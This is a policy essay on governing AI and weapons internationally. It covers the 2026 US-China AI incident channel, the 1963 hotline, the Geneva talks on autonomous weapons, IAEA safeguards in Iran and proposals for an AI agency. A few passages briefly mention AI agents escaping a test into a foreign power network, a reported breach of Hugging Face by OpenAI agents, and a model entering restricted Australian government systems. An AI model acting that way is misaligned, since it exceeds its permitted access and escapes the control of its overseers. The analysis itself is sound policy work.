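On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent said afterwards he wanted an "incident line" for constant communication. As a next step, he wanted the two countries to agree on procedures for dealing with uncontrollable AI agents, and with criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The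 US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the negotiators left American chip export controls out of the proposal, and a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

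Bessent explained the American aims in a speech on 10 November, and Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary of that meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but he did not explain what these were.

### What the channel is for

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and enter the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. The channel would let the US government quickly tell them it was an accident. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced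 models before release.

The governments have not said how this would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists three gaps in their public statements, and there is no sign that the Shenzhen meeting filled them.

- **Who staffs the channel.** Bessent led the American side of the talks, but the Treasury neither tests AI models nor commands troops. A warning that arrives at three in the morning has to reach someone who can stop a retaliation.
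- **What triggers an alert.** If the threshold is too low, each side will receive a stream of trivial notices. If it is too high, neither will hear about the near misses that come before a disaster.
- **What must follow.** The recipient might have to acknowledge the message, hold back its forces or share evidence, or it might have no duties at all.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a technical failure could still look like an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

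An incident channel is also limited because a government can only report what it knows. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI apparently took days to recognise that the agents were its own and had no federal duty to report them. China would also have to decide whether to believe a message that blamed an intrusion on a private company's mistake.

### What each government put in writing

The two September announcements match closely. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, in the wording of the White House text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American phrase,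 according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*.

The US and Chinese accounts differ more over the military. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to the Chinese account, as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI in general to remain under human control.

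| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision | The same | Both governments' summaries |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Both governments' announcements |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Humans always take part | AI stays under human control, with no mention of the military | No joint or American text |

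Bessent's own wording also varied, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and finally to a statement that no major operation should begin without a human. These promises differ greatly. Under the last one, a general could order a thousand drones to find and destroy their own targets without anyone approving the individual strikes, because a human would have started the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

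The weaker version would require very little of the United States, which may explain how American diplomats could oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva the same week.

### The hotline of 1963

The obvious precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no quick way to write to each other. A long, conciliatory letter from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in full. A tougher letter arrived before President Kennedy had answered the first. Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomats.

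The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and the link opened that August. Teleprinters exchanged written messages over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. The link used text rather than voice because a written message leaves less room for mistakes than a hurried conversation and gives leaders time to think.

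The messages needed encryption, but neither country wanted to show the other its best ciphers, so the designers used commercially available machines and random keys that each side delivered through its embassy. Operators tested the line every hour, day and night.

Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards it were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war. The Soviet premier also used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance. The superpowers used it again during the 1971 India-Pakistan war and the 1973 Middle East war, and after the Soviet invasion of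 Afghanistan in 1979.

The 1963 memorandum that set up the US-Soviet hotline said little about when to send a message. A 1971 agreement partly addressed this by requiring each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up permanently staffed centres for routine notices. The US-China AI channel could therefore start with vague rules and refine them later, but the hotline had hourly tests and full-time staff from the beginning.

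The United States and Russia set a closer precedent for AI in 2013, when they agreed to use those centres for warnings about cyber incidents. In 2016 the Obama administration sent a message through this channel telling Russia to stop interfering in the American election. Russia received the message, but the United States could not use the channel to force an admission.

### Why calls to Beijing have gone unanswered

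The United States and China already have lines like this. They agreed in 1998 to set up one between their leaders and in 2008 to set up another between their defence ministries, but China has repeatedly left American calls unanswered during crises. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023, China refused a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

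Some of this silence was deliberate. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues and said openly that it was responding to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives. After the balloon incident, its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. In 2023, China also objected to American sanctions on its defence minister. The two militaries resumed high-level contact only after Biden and Xi met that November.

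China also has a strategic reason to be wary of reliable crisis lines. It wants American ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast, and Chinese officials worry that such lines would make the United States more willing to send them. American officials want to remove the uncertainty about what would happen in a crisis, but China sees it as part of its deterrent.

A third explanation is that Chinese officers cannot speak for the country until the party leadership has agreed on a position, which may take hours or days. That would fit China's silence in 2001, but outsiders have little direct evidence of what happened inside the Chinese government.

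For an AI channel, slow clearance is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the two governments could agree in advance on short technical notices that duty officers may send and acknowledge without asking their leaders. A civilian channel might be less provocative than a military one. But if China treats contact as a favour it can withdraw, it could withdraw from an AI channel too, perhaps in response to new chip controls.

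### How one state can stop the UN talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive suffering or to strike civilians and soldiers alike. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and each binds only the states that accept it.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target from a screen is not autonomous, although a software update might make it autonomous.

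The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out. This consensus rule is the reverse of pooling. A state may want to block a protocol even if it could decline to join, because the protocol would still give other governments a standard for judging that state's weapons, and the state's arms customers might sign.

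The consensus rule has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers, which no army yet relied on, but they could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, which many armies used. In 1997 Canada and other governments negotiated a mine ban outside the convention, without the United States, Russia or China. Five countries that border Russia have recently left that treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

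### The draft text and the votes

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014 and gave the work to a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2023 they asked the group to draft the elements of an international instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

The 2025 drafts would have banned autonomous weapons that could not be used in line with the laws of war. Other autonomous weapons would have faced limits on targets, area and duration, and would have required enough human judgement and control for the circumstances. The experts reached consensus on a set of elements before the November 2026 conference, according to Anews. They had not yet settled the instrument's legal status.

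Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The resolutions called for reports and consultations but did not restrict any weapon. The United States voted for the first, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a new text, which the Assembly's disarmament committee passed by 156 to 5. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the same committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

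### The result in November 2026

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that delegates reached a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November.

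The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that supports new law found the outcome disappointing but thought it "could have been much worse" (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026, translated).

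The states made progress that week by moving from discussing elements to writing an instrument, but any of them can still block a binding protocol in 2028. According to InfoCom, some observers and former military officials want supporters to prepare a process outside the convention, as governments did with mines. Supporters could then write stricter rules, though probably without several of the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

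### Why the channel was easier to agree on

The weapons talks are close to the best test of the theories of delegation, which is a slow-moving issue with potential for violence. Governments had years to negotiate, so if urgency were the main obstacle, they should have made more progress. They were not even debating an inspectorate or a court. The United States, Russia and Israel resisted binding rules, which suggests that potential for violence can prevent cooperation even when there is no emergency.

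Fear of military disadvantage helps explain why a few states refused in Geneva, but the consensus rule let their refusal stop everyone else. The General Assembly could open weapons negotiations by majority vote, which is how it appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI. A majority can produce a treaty, but it can't make the best-armed states give up a weapon. The General Assembly opened negotiations by majority vote on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

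The US and China agreed to cooperate through the incident channel, but they did not delegate anything. Each government will decide for itself what to report, what to believe and how to respond. The channel is therefore not a counterexample, even though an AI incident between two nuclear powers could be both urgent and violent.

How much a state could lose if its partner broke a promise is therefore a better guide to what it will accept than how dangerous the subject is. If China never sends a warning, the United States is roughly where it was before. But if the United States gave up autonomous weapons and China secretly kept them, the United States might lose a war. This cheating would also be hard to detect, because an inspector could count drones but might not be able to tell from the outside whether their software waits for human approval. In the earlier formula, the channel has a small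 L, while a ban has a large L and a low d.

The channel carries some risk. A government could use a false alert to delay the response to a real attack, and an honest alert could reveal a weakness. But either government can reduce these risks by limiting what it says and keeping its forces on guard.

Needing agreement from only two governments also helped, as with the central banks' swap lines. But the number of parties can't be the whole explanation, because dozens of states agreed to ban blinding lasers, and two states with working phone lines often failed to talk.

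The slow pace of the Geneva talks gave states time to build autonomous weapons. When the talks began, few armies depended on these weapons, so a ban would have required less sacrifice than it would now. Weapons with autonomous functions have since appeared in the wars in Ukraine and Sudan and in the Middle East. Frudd reports that five days after the Washington summit, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

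Ukraine is an exception to this pattern, which shows that a high potential for violence does not by itself determine a government's position. Drones are essential to its war effort, yet it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It may have calculated that Russia would block it anyway, or that good relations with the protocol's European supporters mattered more than the freedom it would give up.

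### What other countries lose

The US-China channel carries warnings only between those two governments. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A similar intrusion into a Chinese database might call for a message through the new channel, but Australia would have to rely on the company or on its alliance with the United States for a warning.

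The United States and China will also decide which incidents are serious, and they will naturally think first of those that could lead to war between them. An accident that shuts down hospitals in Kenya might not qualify. In UN negotiations, Kenya could have proposed a different threshold, and a treaty would have given it a text to quote when a larger state violated it. Nobody can hold Trump or Xi to the exact terms of an unpublished conversation. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, so other countries can't expect him to bring the understanding to the UN.

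The US-China rivalry can also harm other countries. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China offers an alternative and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). But a small country that negotiates with China on its own has little more bargaining power than it has with the United States.

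Still, everyone gains if the channel prevents a war, and agreements between great powers can spread. Weeks after the hotline memorandum of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a treaty banning most nuclear tests and opened it to all other states, and more than 100 joined. France and Britain set up their own lines to Moscow later in the 1960s. The United States and China could help other states by publishing the form of their alerts and the threshold for sending one. They could also promise to warn any country where an incident is under way, which would not require them to share the technical details behind the warning.

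## Nuclear inspection: what states delegated and what they kept

More than 180 countries have agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, even though nuclear weapons can do far more damage than the autonomous weapons that states failed to restrict in Geneva. Many proposals for an AI agency are modeled on the IAEA, which can report a country for breaking the rules but cannot punish it. Governments settled on this arrangement after a much more ambitious plan failed.

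### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of its officials and advisers, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, studied how to keep other countries from building them. The group saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its government intended.

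According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the group proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would be the sole owner of the technology. The Authority would run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. An inspector who found an enrichment plant under national control would not have to prove what it was for, because no government would be allowed to own one.

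Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented the plan to a UN commission on 14 June 1946 and added punishments for violations. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon. The offences he listed included possessing a bomb, separating material for one and seizing one of the Authority's plants, as Evatt told the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the new system was working.

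The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with governments first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, according to a telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to Moscow, explains that the Authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and the United States could count on a majority.

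The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). But the commission could only advise the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks stayed deadlocked, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch had asked states to delegate or pool all five functions at once, for a weapon that only the United States had. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory and stopped its programme first, it would have had to trust the Americans to disarm later. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had no reliable way to detect a Soviet bomb.

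Delegates privately called the Baruch Plan's veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, but a milder plan might have failed too. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think any agreement was possible or even desirable.

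### An agency with a narrower task

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international nuclear body in a speech to the UN in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Governments kept their own plants. The agency was to help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not use that help for weapons. This help gave countries without nuclear technology a reason to join.

At first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check only what governments chose to place under its supervision. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, member countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers made no such promise, though they have since voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined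 the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The IAEA does not inspect existing arsenals. The United States and Russia inspected each other's under a series of bilateral treaties until Russia stopped allowing visits in 2022 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The nuclear powers gave up almost nothing to the IAEA and got an inspectorate for everyone else. Other countries got some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb, which may have mattered more to them than the unequal terms.

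### How safeguards work

1. **Declaration.** A government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and gives it the design of each plant that handles the material.
2. **Accounting.** Inspectors compare the books with what they measure. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should have 520 kg. If they measure only 517 kg, the other 3 kg could be a measurement error or a theft.
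3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors put numbered seals on containers and install cameras in storage areas. If a seal is intact, they do not have to measure the contents again.
4. **Inspection.** They visit to count items, take samples, check the seals and review the recordings. Wipes from walls and equipment can reveal tiny traces of uranium that the government never declared.
5. **Referral.** The agency's Director General reports problems to its Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. If the Board finds a country in non-compliance, it reports the country to the UN Security Council.

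Accounting works less well at large plants. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. This is one reason the agency also needs seals and cameras.

Accounting also can't reveal an undeclared plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. Since 1997 the agency has offered countries an additional protocol that requires them to declare more and let inspectors visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Countries have to accept it separately, and Iran has applied it only for limited periods.

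The agency has a rule of thumb for how much material could make one bomb, and a goal for how soon it should notice that this much is missing.

| Material | Enough for one bomb | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
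| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The detection goals roughly follow how long a government would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The agency estimates three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, but only seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal. A government with such metal could finish the parts before inspectors were due to detect it.

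In the earlier formula, inspection helps by raising d, the share of the loss that a warning lets a state avoid. The warning has to come early to help much. With L at 90, a warning that prevents half the loss lowers the confidence a state needs in its partner only from 90% to 82%. Inspection can therefore help a country's rivals more when that country holds only low-enriched uranium, because they then have months to respond.

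### Two conventions in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. By 26 September the IAEA's members had adopted two conventions.

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a country must immediately notify others if an accident could send dangerous radiation across its borders. It can tell them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the warning on. Under the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, a country may ask the IAEA or other governments for help, and each government decides whether it can give any.

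Experts drafted both texts in about four weeks that summer. They worked quickly partly because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and its members had a place to meet and a staff to support them. The Soviet Union also wanted an agreement, although it had the most reason to be embarrassed. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an early warning system less than three weeks after the accident. The Cuban missile crisis had similarly led to quick agreement on the 1963 hotline.

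Governments also gave up very little. They agreed to report their own accidents but did not have to admit investigators. The duty to notify does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear powers said they would report voluntarily. A government can also still fail to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists later traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident and faced no penalty under the convention.

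### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran. The IAEA's inspectors confirmed breaches, its Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions.

In a 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. Inspectors could continuously monitor enrichment plants and follow the supply chain from uranium mines to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that the agreement increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

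The negotiators also found a way around the veto, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them.

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the agreement did too little to stop Iran from getting a bomb and did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but it had no power to make the United States stay. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then breached them step by step. It stopped applying the additional protocol in 2021 and removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022.

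Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025. Russia and China do not recognise that the sanctions are back, and Najafi (2026) cited their position in Iran's defence in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. Under the sanctions procedure, no state could veto the sanctions' return, but governments still had to carry them out.

### From the finding to the strikes

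On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The dispute was about past activities. The agency had not found that Iran was building a bomb, but it was worried about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for weapons.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
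| 13 June | Israel begins bombing nuclear and other sites |
| 22 June | The United States bombs three nuclear sites |
| 2 July | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 20 November | The Board demands details of Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel go to war with Iran again |
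| June 2026 | The United States and Iran sign a memorandum that provides for IAEA supervision |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council |

The finding did not authorise anyone to use force, and Israel must have planned such a large operation well before the vote. Israel said it was acting against an imminent threat, although American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later. This fits the idea that states act alone when they judge a problem urgent and violent. The attackers could consult an inspectorate, but it could only provide information.

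The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. IAEA (2026) reports that inspectors stopped work when the bombing began and left by the end of June for their own safety. IAEA (2025) records that they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025, but they never returned to the bombed ones.

Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kg each if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of it survived. The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency's inspectors were due to see the plant on the day Israel attacked.

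In the latest quarter, IAEA inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, though this does not prove that it has (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Iran's ambassador told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" and that the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors because of the danger. The four Western governments behind the referral reply that no technical reason prevents a visit. Iran has also made access depend on a wider deal with the United States. In late November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times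 of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

The safety argument is strongest for visits during the fighting, and it does not explain why Iran has refused even to state in writing where its uranium is. But The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran also says the agency would pass classified information to Iran's attackers. They could use a truthful declaration to choose targets. Iran has offered no public proof that the agency leaks. It could be using the fear of leaks as an excuse to hide a weapons programme, or it could be sincere, and outsiders would see much the same behaviour in either case.

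The Board's referral has not changed this so far. Under the IAEA's founding statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that it put off doing so three times and took 15 months in all. The Security Council met on the matter in October 2026. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

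### The trade-off between inspection and secrecy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse inspection strong enough to catch cheating because it would also expose secrets that an enemy could use in a war. Arms control's rarity is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, but the paper finds this incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

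In their model, one state can arm secretly while another monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state will keep its promise only if

(s + (1 − s) × t) × R ≥ s × G − k.

Here s is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and t is the chance that monitors detect a round that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

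With invented values of 10 for R, 100 for G and 2 for k, monitors must catch at least 78% of attempts if s is 10%. If the weapon takes longer to build and s is only 5%, catching 26% is enough. If any inspection able to catch more than half of attempts would reveal so much that the monitoring state would be tempted to attack, the two states could agree to limit the weapon that takes longer to build but not the one that can be built quickly.

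Agreements made between the two world wars fit this pattern. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see in the shipyard. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models, and only intrusive inspection would have detected the change. Britain opposed such inspection partly because it would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

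Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

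Iraq is the bleakest of these cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

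Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could in principle avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. The IAEA has roughly this role, and confidentiality rules and the right to reject individual inspectors make it easier for states to accept. But a state has to believe that its enemies can't obtain what the monitor learns, and Iraq was right to doubt this.

The trade-off helps explain why governments delegated inspections of nuclear material but not of weapons. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and few, and most are civilian, so inspectors learn little there about a country's armed forces. Work on the bomb needs less space and may take place on a military base. The 2015 agreement with Iran therefore included extensive monitoring of civilian plants but no routine monitoring of military bases.

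Biological weapons are even harder to inspect, because small laboratories can do both medical and military work. The treaty that bans them has no inspectorate, and a large secret Soviet programme went undetected under it. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed system of checks partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

But the trade-off does not fully explain why the United States left the Iran agreement, since the inspections were working and several US objections had nothing to do with them. Domestic politics can also help arms control. Vaynman argued in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leader can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). The 1987 missile treaty may be an example, since Gorbachev had come to power two years earlier and discounted his generals'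 objections to inspection.

### Which functions states delegated

| Function | Who performs it |
| --- | --- |
| Assessing facts | The IAEA's staff, though tips about secret sites often come from governments' spies |
| Setting rules | States, through treaties and safeguards agreements, while the IAEA sets technical goals |
| Monitoring compliance | The IAEA, in countries without nuclear weapons |
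| Deciding in a particular case | The Board's 35 member countries, by majority vote |
| Enforcing the decision | The Security Council, subject to the veto, and states acting alone |

States delegated monitoring and much of the fact-finding to international staff. They kept the decision on whether a country had broken the rules as a collective one, made by vote of the IAEA Board, where a majority outvoted Russia and China 23 to 3 in September 2026. States kept enforcement for themselves, and the nuclear powers kept their arsenals outside the inspection system.

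States therefore delegated some inspection despite the high potential for violence. They accepted inspectors because the danger developed slowly enough that a warning would leave time to respond, and because inspectors learned little of military value at civilian plants. Both conditions weakened in Iran. Its uranium was closer to weapons grade, so a warning would leave less time to respond, and after the bombing the location of that uranium became a military secret.

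## Proposals for an international AI agency

Outside the EU, no international body has the right to test a frontier model or demand a developer's records. Researchers, company leaders and campaigners have proposed agencies that would have such rights, usually modelled on existing bodies such as the IAEA or the UN's aviation agency. The proposals differ most on what should happen to a state that disobeys.

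### Four institutions from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of the options, describes four institutions, which could be new or could grow out of existing ones. Several of the researchers who wrote it worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

| Institution | What it would do | Existing model | Main difficulties |
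| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess opportunities and risks | The IPCC | Little research to review, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA | AI changes faster than standards, and states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | The same systems could help attackers |
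| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Developers may refuse access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from them |

The Commission would assess facts, while the Governance Organization would set rules and might monitor compliance. The Collaborative and the Safety Project would mainly provide services. States would handle punishment themselves. They could deny a country that broke the rules computing power or the Collaborative's technology, or refuse its AI exports.

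The IAEA offered a similar bargain when it helped countries use nuclear energy in return for inspections. But its inspectors can keep visiting a reactor, while a country that obtains a model's parameters can copy them and run them in secret.

The UN panel now does roughly the Commission's job. Nobody has set up the Governance Organization, and standards committees, the network of testing institutes and, in Europe, the AI Office share its tasks. Ho and colleagues foresaw that an organisation governing only the most advanced models would have to keep changing which models it covers, because frontier models soon become outdated and widely available. They thought small groups of states might have to deal with urgent risks first, but warned that these groups may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

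### Certifying countries instead of companies

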